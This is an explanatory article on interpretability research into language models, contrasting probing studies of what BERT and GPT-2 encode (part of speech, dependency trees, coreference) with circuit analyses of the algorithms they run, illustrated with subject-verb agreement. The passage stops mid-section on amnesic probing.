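# What language models encode and which algorithms they run: two questions in interpretability research

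## The two questions and where they came from

A language model is a neural network, trained on large amounts of text, that estimates which word belongs in a given place. Interpretability research studies what happens inside such a network, often using inputs as short as "The keys to the cabinet". An English speaker continues with "are". A model should do the same, even though "cabinet", the noun nearest to the verb, is singular and would take "is". *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) uses this fragment to introduce a test of whether neural networks can learn English grammar.

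A language model's output probabilities show whether it prefers "are" to "is" when the subject is "keys". Researchers also ask two questions about what happens inside the model. The first is whether its internal states, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to its answer, encode that "keys" is a plural noun and the subject. The second is what steps lead from "keys" to "are".

To answer the first question, researchers identify a property and where the model encodes it, such as grammatical number at the word "keys" from the third layer onward. To answer the second, they identify the procedure the model uses, and several procedures would work for this input. The model could find the subject and match its number, or it could match the first noun, which gives "are" here but the wrong verb after "Near the cabinets the key". Knowing that the model's states encode the number of "keys" does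 not settle which procedure it uses. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) calls the two lines of work semantic interpretation (the study of the representations that a model learns and uses) and algorithmic interpretation (the study of the operations it performs on them), and describes them as related but fundamentally distinct.

### The parts of a transformer

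Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are mostly whole words and sometimes pieces of words. For example, OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes the usual training method, next-word prediction. The model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, so that the error on the same text would be smaller.

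Most early work on the first question centred on BERT, which was trained differently. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) set out to build a model in which every layer uses the words on both sides of a given position. They therefore hid some words at random and trained the model to fill them in, a task called masked-word prediction. BERT also learned to tell whether one sentence had followed another in the original text. To use the running example with BERT, we extend the sentence and hide the verb: "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table".

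At each token a transformer keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or, in large models, tens of thousands of numbers. The vector starts out as an embedding, a fixed list that stands for the token itself, and then passes through a stack of layers. No layer replaces the vector. Each one reads it, computes something and adds the result, so that the vector is a running sum of the embedding and everything the layers have contributed so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. If $x$ is the stream before a layer, the layer does two things in turn:

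$$x' = x + \sum_h h(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x')$$

The $h$ are attention heads, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block of neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

Attention heads move information between tokens. For the token at position $i$, a head computes

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

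Here $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much position $j$ contributes. The learned matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head reads at the source and what it writes at the destination. Elhage and colleagues stress that $A$, which determines where the information comes from, is separable from $W_O W_V$, which determines what the head carries over. GPT-3 has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers, 9,216 in all.

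An MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream at one token's position, passes it through a simple non-linear function, multiplies a fixed vector by the result and adds that to the stream at the same position. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues estimate that these layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

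The transformer architecture already limits the possible answers to the second question. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a next-word model predicts the next word from the residual stream at "cabinet", the last token. The embedding of "cabinet" contains no information about "keys", and MLP neurons cannot read from other positions. So if the model predicts "are" because "keys" is plural, at least one attention head must have moved that information to "cabinet", either directly from "keys" or through "to" and "the". Experiments are needed to find out which heads do this and exactly what information they move.

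The two literatures use different terms for the same vectors, which can mislead a reader who moves between them. Papers on BERT mostly use "embeddings" for what Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream, and the word covers the vectors that come out of each layer as well as those that go into the first.

### Three terms from linguistics

Most of the properties researchers have looked for inside language models come from grammar. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) covers eight kinds of property, three of which recur throughout the literature.

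A word's part of speech is its class, such as noun for "keys" and verb for "are". Linguists usually annotate text with finer labels than those of school grammar. The Penn Treebank, a widely used annotated corpus of English, has separate labels for singular and plural nouns, so its part-of-speech labels already include the grammatical number that the verb must agree with.

A dependency tree links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on, called its head (unrelated to an attention head), and labels the link. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a link labeled "nominal subject" joins "keys" directly to "are". "Cabinet" is part of the phrase that modifies "keys" and has no such link to the verb. The tree therefore identifies the noun that determines the verb form, which word order alone does not, since "cabinet" is next to the verb and "keys" is three words further back.

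Coreference is the relation between two expressions that refer to the same thing. In an example from Tenney and colleagues, "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", "Disney" and "it" corefer. Grammar alone is often not enough to determine whether two expressions corefer. In another of their sentences, "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", a reader has to use the meaning to work out that "they" are the characters.

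### From recurrent networks to BERT

Programmers gave older language-processing software this kind of information, such as parts of speech and parse trees, as ready-made features. Neural networks outperformed that software without using these features. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, trace much of the early analysis to this change, since researchers wanted to know how the networks captured the concepts that the older systems had used as features. This helps explain why researchers approached the first question with a list of linguistic properties drawn up in advance.

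Focused work on linguistic structure in these networks began around 2016 with recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and carry a single state forward. Linzen and colleagues studied agreement between subject and verb because it depends on the sentence's tree structure, which these networks have no built-in way to represent. They collected about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia, cut each one off before a present-tense verb, and trained a small network to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong in 0.83% of cases. That low rate overstates the network's ability, because most sentences are easy. A comparison network that saw only the nouns, in order, was wrong about 5% of the time. The informative cases had an attractor, a noun that stands between subject and verb and differs from the subject in number, like "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet".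 When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the error rate rose to 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones. A network trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the hardest sentences.

Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words was not enough for a model to learn this part of grammar, but results from later models overturned that conclusion. Millière reports that BERT, tested on the same task in 2019, was right almost every time, and that adding attractors made no noticeable difference. Nobody had taught BERT any grammar, so the obvious next step was to look inside it for the grammar it had learned.

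The first BlackboxNLP workshop, held in October 2018 for researchers analysing neural models of language, drew 75 submissions, and more than 600 people signed up (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, or natural language processing). BERT appeared the same month and set new records on eleven standard language tasks, which made it an obvious model to study. Less than two years later, Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) surveyed over 150 studies of BERT in *A Primer in BERTology*. They sorted the findings by kind of knowledge (syntax, meaning, facts about the world) and by location (embeddings, attention heads, layers), which is a fair outline of the first question as the field then understood it. On syntax, they reported that researchers could recover much of a sentence's dependency tree from BERT's token vectors, but that no single attention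 head contained the whole tree.

Researchers have kept studying this question since BERT. *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* (López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues, 2025) reviews 160 studies of linguistic knowledge inside transformers and criticizes most papers for covering only one phenomenon or a few models, and mainly English. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of syntax alone, notes that the field has no general picture yet of what these models know about it, and summarizes the evidence so far from 337 articles.

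### From image classifiers to language models

The second question came to language model research from research on vision. In March 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues published *Zoom In*, the first in a series of articles on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They proposed studying the network neuron by neuron and weight by weight, and argued that small groups of connected neurons, which they called circuits, carry out algorithms that a person can read.

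Their clearest case is a family of neurons that respond to curves, each to a curve at one orientation. These neurons take their input mainly from cruder curve and line detectors in an earlier layer. The weights from an earlier detector of the same orientation are strongly positive along the shape of the curve, and those from detectors of the opposite orientation are negative. The neuron thus detects whether each point along a possible curve has a small piece of curve at the right orientation. Olah and colleagues then set all the weights by hand to match this description, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the originals. Such a description goes beyond listing what a neuron responds to. It is specific enough to build from and to refute, since someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what an edit to its weights will do.

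Part of the group moved to the AI company Anthropic and began studying language models. There Elhage and colleagues set out to reverse engineer transformers, much as a programmer might try to turn a compiled program, a file of machine instructions, back into readable source code. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compared the network's parameters to the compiled program and its architecture to the machine that runs it. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because a compiled program usually comes from source code that somebody wrote, whereas a trained network does not, so a short, readable version of the network may not exist.

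Elhage and colleagues at first studied only transformers with at most two layers and no MLP neurons, and they called their lack of progress on those neurons a major weakness of the work. In the two-layer models they found an algorithm they named the induction head. Suppose a text contains "A B" and, later, "A" again. At "B", a head in the first layer writes into the residual stream that the previous token was "A". At the second "A", a head in the second layer attends to the position with that mark, which is "B", and raises the probability that "B" comes next. Neither head alone explains the prediction, and the second head's attention weights show where it attends but not how it finds that position.

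### A difference of emphasis

Elhage and colleagues wanted to explain how a model gets from input to output, and they named this as one of their goals, in contrast with earlier papers that described the patterns of attention heads. They also preferred their "mechanistic" approach to "top-down probing", which trains classifiers to read chosen properties off the model's states. But the two lines of research overlapped, because researchers in the BERT tradition also intervened on models, and did so early. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, trained classifiers to read the subject's number from the states of a recurrent language model while it processed sentences like the one about the keys. They found that when the model went on to choose the wrong verb, the problem often began at the subject, before any attractor had appeared. They then used the same classifiers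 to alter the model's states just after the subject, and its accuracy on the verb rose considerably. Rogers and colleagues recommended more work on what BERT relies on when it makes a prediction.

Circuit research in turn depends on reading representations. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that curve detectors exist, and four of them concern only what makes the neurons respond. This dependence is hard to avoid, because anyone who proposes that a model follows a procedure such as "match the verb to the subject's number" has to say which internal state represents the subject's number. Davies and Khakzar make a related point using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing an information-processing system, which are its goal, its representations and algorithms, and its physical implementation. Both questions fall on the second level.

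Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe two research communities. One grew up around computational linguistics conferences. The other, "mechanistic interpretability", came to language models from computer vision, and many of its members joined out of concern about the risks of advanced AI. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that when the second group also began training classifiers on models' internal states, it repeated many of the criticisms the first group had already made of the method.

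## What it means to say that a model encodes a linguistic property

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal states. When a probe succeeds, researchers usually write that the model "encodes" the property. They have used the word for several different claims, and from 2019 onward they argued at length about which of these a probe can support.

### The probing procedure

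To probe a model for part of speech, researchers start with sentences in which annotators have labeled every word, so that "keys" carries the label for plural nouns. They run the sentences through the model and save the vector at each word after each layer. The model stays frozen, which means that nothing in the later steps changes its weights. Otherwise the result would show what the model could learn about parts of speech, and the question is what it has already learned. The researchers then train one classifier per layer on most of the saved vectors. The simplest kind gives each label a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector $h$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

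$$p(\text{label} \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. The researchers then run the classifier on vectors from held-out data and count how often it picks the annotators' label.

This recipe leaves several choices open. If the model splits a word into three tokens, the word has three vectors, and researchers must choose which one represents it. Li and Subramani (2025) used the last token's vector in *Model Internal Sleuthing* and note that this may not suit every model. The classifier can be linear, like the one above, or a small neural network, which can also pick up patterns that no weighted sum can express.

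A probe's accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) probed GPT-2, a 12-layer next-word model that OpenAI released in 2019, using 48 part-of-speech labels. A linear probe on the last layer chose the right label for 89.56% of words, and a small neural network that could draw on all 12 layers reached 94.01%. Random guessing would be right 2.08% of the time, and always choosing the most common label 12.58%. Both probes do far better than these baselines, but the baselines are weak, and the choice of stronger ones turned out to matter a great deal.

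For years, comparison across models was patchy. *Holmes*, a 2024 paper that introduced a benchmark of linear probes on 208 datasets, reviewed earlier studies covering over 200 probing tasks and 150 language models. It found that only three of the models had been probed on more than a fifth of the tasks.

### Finding a syntax tree in distances

A part-of-speech label belongs to one word. A dependency tree belongs to the whole sentence, and no single vector need contain it. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, therefore looked for the tree in the distances between vectors. The tree distance $d_T$ between two words is the number of links on the path that joins them. Hewitt and Manning asked whether there is one matrix $B$, the same for every sentence, that maps a model's vectors to new vectors whose squared distances equal the tree distances:

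$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2$$

They trained $B$ on annotated sentences to make the mismatch as small as possible, dividing by the squared sentence length $|s|^2$ so that long sentences do not dominate:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| \, d_T(i,j) - \lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \, \right|$$

The distance is squared because any tree can then be placed in a space with enough dimensions so that the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. Plain distances would not work for most trees. Suppose each link has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and following a link means moving one unit in that direction. By Pythagoras, two words three links apart then lie at a squared distance of exactly 3.

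Take the sentence "Keys in water rust". In the annotation scheme that Hewitt and Manning used, "in" depends on "keys", "water" depends on "in", and "keys" depends on "rust". Suppose a model's vectors had only four numbers each:

- keys: (0, 0, 0, 2)
- in: (1.0, 0.2, 0, 0)
- water: (1.0, 1.1, 0.1, 2)
- rust: (0.1, 0, 1.0, 0)

The last number marks nouns, which is useful to know but has nothing to do with the tree. Suppose also that training has arrived at a $B$ that keeps the first three numbers and drops the fourth:

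$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The squared distances, before and after applying $B$, come out as follows.

| Pair | Tree distance | Squared distance without $B$ | Squared distance with $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys, in | 1 | 5.04 | 1.04 |
| in, water | 1 | 4.82 | 0.82 |
| keys, rust | 1 | 5.01 | 1.01 |
| keys, water | 2 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| in, rust | 2 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
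| water, rust | 3 | 6.83 | 2.83 |

We can build a tree from the distances by sorting the word pairs from nearest to farthest and linking each pair in turn, skipping any two words that a path already joins. The result is the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total length. With $B$, the procedure links "in" to "water", "keys" to "rust" and "keys" to "in", and all three links are correct. Without $B$, it first links "in" to "rust", then "keys" to "water", and gets only one of the three links right. Joining each word to its neighbor gets two right but misses the link between "keys" and "rust", which determines whether the verb is "rust" or "rusts".

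Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions and real matrices mix them freely, but the scoring is the same. In the larger of the two main BERT models, Hewitt and Manning recovered 82.5% of links from layer 15 of 24. Linking each word to the next recovered 48.9%, so word order alone reveals a good deal of English syntax. Vectors from a recurrent network with random weights gave 59.8%. The links have no direction, so a second probe estimates each word's depth in the tree as $\lVert Bh_i\rVert^2$, and the shallower word in a linked pair is the head. López-Otal and colleagues count this study among those that prompted the search for other linguistic knowledge in transformers.

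Word meaning could also put "keys" close to "rust", since anyone who knows that keys rust and water does not could guess the subject without parsing the sentence. Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained probes on ordinary text and tested them on nonsense sentences that keep the grammar but replace the content words with invented ones. Scores fell in every setting, by an average of 15.4 percentage points for one type of probe, so part of the original score came from word meaning. Most scores still stayed above the baselines.

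### The pipeline claim

Hewitt and Manning's best scores came from BERT's middle layers, which suggests that different properties might be encoded in different layers. *What do you learn from context?* introduced edge probing, which provides a common format for testing this across many properties. The probe receives the vectors of one or two stretches of a sentence and must choose a label. In the sentence about Disney as a global brand, the correct label for "Disney" alone is "organization", and the correct label for the pair "Disney" and "it" in the coreference task is "true". Since the probe doesn't receive the rest of the sentence, any information it needs about the context must already be in those vectors.

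Older language software worked as a pipeline. It tagged parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then found names, then worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles), and finally resolved coreference, with each stage building on the one before. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reported that BERT's layers follow the same sequence. They had two ways of placing a task in the stack. In one, the probe reads a weighted average of all layers and learns the weights $s_\ell$ during training, and the task's center of gravity is $\sum_\ell \ell \, s_\ell$. In the other, they trained a series of probes, each of which could read the layers from 0 up to some layer $\ell$, and recorded how much each added layer raised the score. With $\Delta_\ell$ for that gain, the expected layer is

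$$\bar{E}[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell \, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell} \Delta_\ell}$$

If a probe scores 60 on the embeddings alone, 80 with layer 1 added, 88 with layer 2 and 90 with layer 3, the gains are 20, 8 and 2. The expected layer is the average of the layer numbers weighted by these gains, (1 × 20 + 2 × 8 + 3 × 2) / 30 = 1.4.

The order was a tendency across many sentences. Tenney, Das and Pavlick also saw BERT revise earlier decisions in individual sentences. For example, in a sentence about a player who "smoked" Toronto, probes on lower layers labeled "Toronto" as a place. Probes on higher layers, which reflected the baseball context, labeled it as an organization, the team.

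The claim was attractive because it suggested that a network trained on raw text had arrived at the same design as human engineers. Later work supported it only in part. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same sequence in a Dutch model and a multilingual one, but a closer look at part-of-speech tagging showed a less tidy order. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022) measured each layer's gain over the previous layer to find where information emerges. They tested two pairs of syntactic tasks and found the expected order in only one.

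Li and colleagues had the most awkward result, a layer order that changed with the measuring method. Instead of training a separate classifier, they appended the words to be labeled to the end of the sentence and had GPT-2 itself predict a label symbol as the next token, training only a short run of vectors placed in front of the input. They then removed all but the 96 of GPT-2's 144 attention heads that served the task best and noted which layers the remaining heads were in. A conventional neural-network probe on GPT-2 gave the pipeline order, or nearly: part of speech, phrase type, semantic roles, names, coreference. The prompting method gave semantic roles, coreference, phrase type, names, part of speech. Some of this disagreement may arise because the conventional order is based on which layers' states the probe draws on most, while the other is based on which layers' heads remain after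 the removal. But if a theory is to rely on "the layer where the model encodes part of speech", that layer should not depend on how it is measured.

One piece of evidence for a rough order comes from a method that doesn't need labels for the properties. In *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, Bai Li (2022) fitted a statistical distribution to the vectors that normal text produces at each layer, then measured how improbable the vectors of odd sentences were. Grammatical errors stood out at earlier layers than oddities of meaning did. In one of the models, violations of common sense did not stand out at any layer.

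*Echoes of BERT*, an October 2025 version of Li and Subramani's study, is the broadest retest so far, covering 25 models from BERT to Llama 3.1. It ran edge probes for eight linguistic tasks and found the same broad order as the 2019 work, with syntax in early layers, meaning and names in the middle, and links across a discourse later. Because it also used the same two layer statistics, it shows that the pattern extends to newer models but not whether another method would find it.

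Their results on single words are more precise. In six languages they probed for a word's lemma, its dictionary form ("key" for "keys"), and for its inflection, such as plural or past tense. In English, linear probes recovered inflection with an accuracy between 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer of every model, so inflection is not confined to particular layers. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the ending of an English word often shows its inflection. Linear accuracy for the lemma started between 0.8 and 1.0 and fell with depth, in one model (DeBERTa-v3-Large) from 0.9 to 0.3. The accuracy of a small neural network trained on the same vectors fell much less. Whether the late layers "encode" the lemma therefore depends on which probe is used.

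### What a probe learns by itself

A probe is a machine learning model trained on examples labeled with the right answers. It might learn to tag words from those examples and use the language model's states only to identify each word. In that case, high accuracy would be weak evidence of what the language model had learned.

One check is to probe a model with random weights, which has learned nothing. On a GPT-2 with random weights, Li and colleagues' linear probe still tagged 38.84% of words correctly and their small neural network 47.89%, three to four times as many as always guessing the most common label would. Random weights still give "keys" and "are" different vectors, so a probe can memorize each word's label.

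*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a second check, in which every distinct word in the vocabulary gets a fixed random label, so that "keys" might always be a preposition. Grammar can't help predict these labels, so the probe can get them right on held-out text only by memorizing words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. Circuit researchers later applied the idea to interventions. Li and colleagues report these figures for GPT-2, all in percent.

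| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity | Real labels, random weights | Random labels, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Small neural network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

The neural network probe is more accurate than the linear probe but much less selective, because it uses its extra capacity mostly to memorize. Li and Subramani also found linear probes more selective than small neural networks, for both lemmas and inflections. So researchers who choose a probe by accuracy alone will tend to choose the one whose accuracy is the weakest evidence that the model encodes the property.

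The two checks can rank methods differently. Prompting is the best method in the table when judged by its score on random weights, since it can do almost nothing without a trained model, but it has the worst selectivity. Li and colleagues traced this conflict to an assumption behind control tasks, that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. If that were true, the neural network probe would do equally well on random labels with any model, but it scores 69.58% with trained GPT-2 and 45.71% with the random one. The likely reason is that a trained model makes a word's identity easy to read, and the random labels depend only on that identity. Selectivity still measures how far a probe's success goes beyond looking up words, but it does not cleanly separate the probe's contribution from the model's.

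Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure that counts the probe's effort. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the vectors, and the sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits a first block of $n_1$ labels without any help, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both sides train a probe on that block, use its probabilities to compress the next block, retrain on everything so far, and continue:

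$$L = n_1 \log_2 K \; - \; \sum_{k \geq 1} \log_2 p_k(\text{labels of block } k{+}1 \mid \text{vectors of block } k{+}1)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probe after training on the first $k$ blocks. Suppose there are 1,000 words to label as singular or plural, and the first 100 labels take 100 bits to encode. If the probe then gives the right label a probability of 0.95 for every remaining word, each of those labels takes 0.074 bits and the total is about 167 bits. If the probability stays at 0.6 until the probe has seen 500 words and then reaches 0.95, the total is about 432 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the second needed far more examples, which suggests that the property was harder to extract from the vectors. Voita and Titov found that this measure distinguished real labels from random ones, and trained models from random ones, in cases where accuracies were close. It also changed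 less than accuracy did when they varied the size of the probe.

### Information and ease of extraction

All of these repairs assume that a simple probe, or a probe that learns fast, is a better witness than a powerful one. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, attacked the assumption with a short argument. If "encode" means "contain information about", there is an exact quantity for it, the mutual information between the property $T$ and the states $R$, which is the amount by which knowing $R$ reduces the uncertainty about $T$. A language model computes its states from the sentence $S$ and from nothing else. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that computing something from $S$ can never add information about $T$:

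$$I(T; R) \leq I(T; S)$$

So BERT's states contain no more information about the parts of speech in a sentence than the sentence itself does. If different sentences always produce different states, the states and the sentence contain the same amount of this information, for a trained BERT and for most random networks alike. Similarly, a reversible cipher preserves all the information in a text without making it easier to read.

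Their argument also reverses the usual advice to keep probes simple. A probe's average error, measured in bits, gives only a lower limit on the mutual information, because a better probe might extract more. The best available probe, however complex, therefore gives the best estimate of how much information is there.

The reasoning is sound, so it is sensible to conclude that probing papers were seldom about the amount of information. In BERT, each layer computes its states from those of the layer below, so by the same inequality the total information about coreference can only stay the same or shrink with depth. Yet probes for coreference get better with depth. Part of the gain comes from attention heads copying information from one position to another, since an edge probe reads only the positions it is given. The inequality allows this because it applies to the states at all positions together.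 The rest of the gain must come from later layers storing the same information in a format that a small classifier can use.

Limiting the probe is justified if the claim is about format. A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum is enough to recover the property. This is an interesting test for a transformer because its attention heads also read the residual stream through matrices and its neurons start from weighted sums. A property that a linear probe can read is at least in a form that later layers could use, though they may not use it. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) found in 32 models that probe scores for syntax did not predict how well the models did on tests of grammar.

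### How much of the state a property accounts for

A property can be easy to extract from a model's state and still account for very little of it. Suppose a state consists of two values. The first ranges evenly from −10 to 10 depending on the word's meaning, and the second is 0.1 for plural words and −0.1 for singular ones. A linear probe will identify grammatical number without error, although this property accounts for about 0.03% of the state's variance. Someone who saw only the probe's accuracy might conclude that the state mostly encodes grammatical number.

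Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, turned the probe around to measure this. Their encoding probe takes known features of a word as input and predicts the model's state with a linear regression. The score is the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the states that the regression misses:

$$UV = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2$$

Researchers fit the regression once with all features and again with one group left out. The rise in unexplained variance measures how much that group adds beyond the others. This puts all features on one scale, which ordinary probes cannot do. In the speech model wav2vec2, a conventional probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. Because the two tasks differ in difficulty, these accuracies don't show that the model's states encode more about speakers than about sounds.

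The two directions differed most clearly in a version of wav2vec2 that Shen and colleagues had trained further to recognize speakers. Conventional probes could still identify speech sounds from its top layers well above the baseline. In the regression, however, leaving out the speech-sound features barely raised the unexplained variance, while leaving out the speaker-identity features pushed it close to 1. Those layers represented almost entirely who was speaking, and speech sounds made up only a small part.

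The evidence for syntax was stronger in BERT. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that seems to find grammar may only be recognizing words. To test this, Shen and colleagues used linear regression to predict BERT's states from a syntactic group of features (part of speech, dependency label, position and depth in the tree) and a lexical group, made up of fixed vectors that represent each word regardless of context. Leaving out the lexical features reduced the explained variance more than leaving out the syntactic ones at every layer, but leaving out the syntactic features also reduced it with the lexical features still present. BERT's states therefore vary with grammar beyond what the words alone would predict. The ranking of the two groups is less secure, as Shen and colleagues point out, because a group with more or richer numbers can explain more variance for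 that reason alone. Linear regression also misses any nonlinear relation.

A property can account for a small share of the variance in a model's states and still be important to the model. Later layers can multiply a small difference by a large weight, so a tenth of a unit along the right direction might decide between "rust" and "rusts". The encoding probe observes states without changing them, so it is no better than a conventional probe at detecting such effects. It does measure how prominent a property is, and a claim that a model encodes a property should not imply prominence unless somebody has measured it.

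### A usable definition

A model encodes a property at a given layer, relative to a kind of probe and a set of baselines, if probes of that kind can predict the property from that layer's states on unseen data better than the baselines do. The claim "GPT-2 encodes part of speech" is therefore shorthand for a more specific numerical result. For example, a linear probe on GPT-2's last layer labels 89.56% of English test words correctly, compared with 38.84% when the same kind of probe is trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, 48.75% when it is trained to predict random labels instead, and 12.58% for always choosing the most common label.

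## Whether an encoded property is used

A probe can show that a model's states encode the subject's grammatical number, but not that the model relies on it when it prefers "are" to "is". To find out, researchers intervene by changing a state during a run and observing the output. A model uses an encoded property if removing or changing it in the model's states alters the output in the expected way. For example, if a model uses the subject's number, changing "plural" to "singular" in its states should make it prefer "is".

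### Two copies of one property

Suppose a model's state just before the verb is two numbers, $(a, b)$. The state is $(1, 1)$ after a plural subject and $(-1, -1)$ after a singular one. The model computes a score $s = 2a$ and predicts "are" if the score is positive and "is" if it is negative. A probe that reads either $a$ or $b$ alone can always tell whether the subject is singular or plural. But the model does not use $b$ to compute the score, so setting $b$ to 0 has no effect on the output.

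Another model has the same states but uses the score $s = 2a + b$. The table shows both models' scores for a plural subject when we remove one of the numbers (set it to 0) or reverse it (change 1 to −1).

| Change | State | Score $2a$ | Score $2a + b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| Remove $a$ | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Remove $b$ | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Reverse $a$ | (−1, 1) | −2 | −1 |
| Reverse $b$ | (1, −1) | 2 | 1 |

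In the model that reads only $a$, that number is necessary for the right answer, because without it the score is 0, which favors neither "are" nor "is". It is also sufficient, because reversing it alone changes "are" to "is". In the model that reads both numbers, neither is necessary, because the model can still answer correctly using the other, but $a$ is still sufficient to determine the answer. A researcher who removed only one number at a time would wrongly conclude that this model uses neither. A property can also be necessary without being sufficient. For example, a model needs the subject's number to predict "are", but it also needs the tense.

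A trained probe gives the most weight to the copy that separates the labels most cleanly. If $a$ were noisy and $b$ exact, the probe would rely on $b$, even in the model whose output does not depend on $b$.

### Properties that the training task did not need

Real networks also encode properties they have no use for. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From about 393,000 training pairs, they selected the 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Because tense never varies in this selection, it cannot help to tell the three answers apart. The researchers trained the same kinds of network on this selection and on an equally large random sample of the original data, then probed both versions for the tense of new sentences.

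Whether tense had varied during training made almost no difference. For one recurrent network, the probe identified the tense of 82.93% of sentences when the network had been trained on the random sample and 82.79% when it had been trained only on past-tense sentences. Guessing would give 50%. Results were similar for the number of the subject and of the object. Ravichander and colleagues used different words to carry the property in the probe's training and test data, so the probe had not simply memorized verbs.

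Much of this accuracy came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on a large amount of text. When the networks started from random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 82% to 61% for the same kind of network. It was still above chance, and again about the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task from strings of the letters a and b, in which one string "follows" from another if both begin with the same letter. They inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller states encoded less of it, so spare capacity may partly explain why such properties persist.

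These experiments used recurrent networks and sums of word vectors, not transformers. They show that a probe can reach high accuracy on a property that is useless for the task. The results don't settle whether a network trained on ordinary data uses tense.

### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed to remove a property from a model's states and measure the damage. If $\theta$ is the weight vector of a linear probe, multiplying a state $h$ by the following matrix deletes the direction that the probe reads and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged:

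$$P = I - \frac{\theta\theta^\top}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}, \qquad h' = Ph$$

In the toy model, a probe with $\theta = (0, 1)$ reads only $b$, and $P$ turns the state $(1, 1)$ into $(1, 0)$. A new probe can still predict the subject's number from $a$, so iterative nullspace projection trains a second probe on what remains, removes its direction too, and repeats until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. With many labels, each round removes about one direction per label.

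Removing those directions also removes anything else the model had stored along them, so Elazar and colleagues added two checks. In one, they removed the same number of random directions, which should do less harm if the property itself matters. In the other, they gave the damaged model the correct label as extra input and retrained its output step. If accuracy recovers, the missing information was mostly the label.

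They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, where each state has 768 numbers, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. The intact model scored 94% because the word was visible in the input. The figures below are percentages, except for the number of directions.

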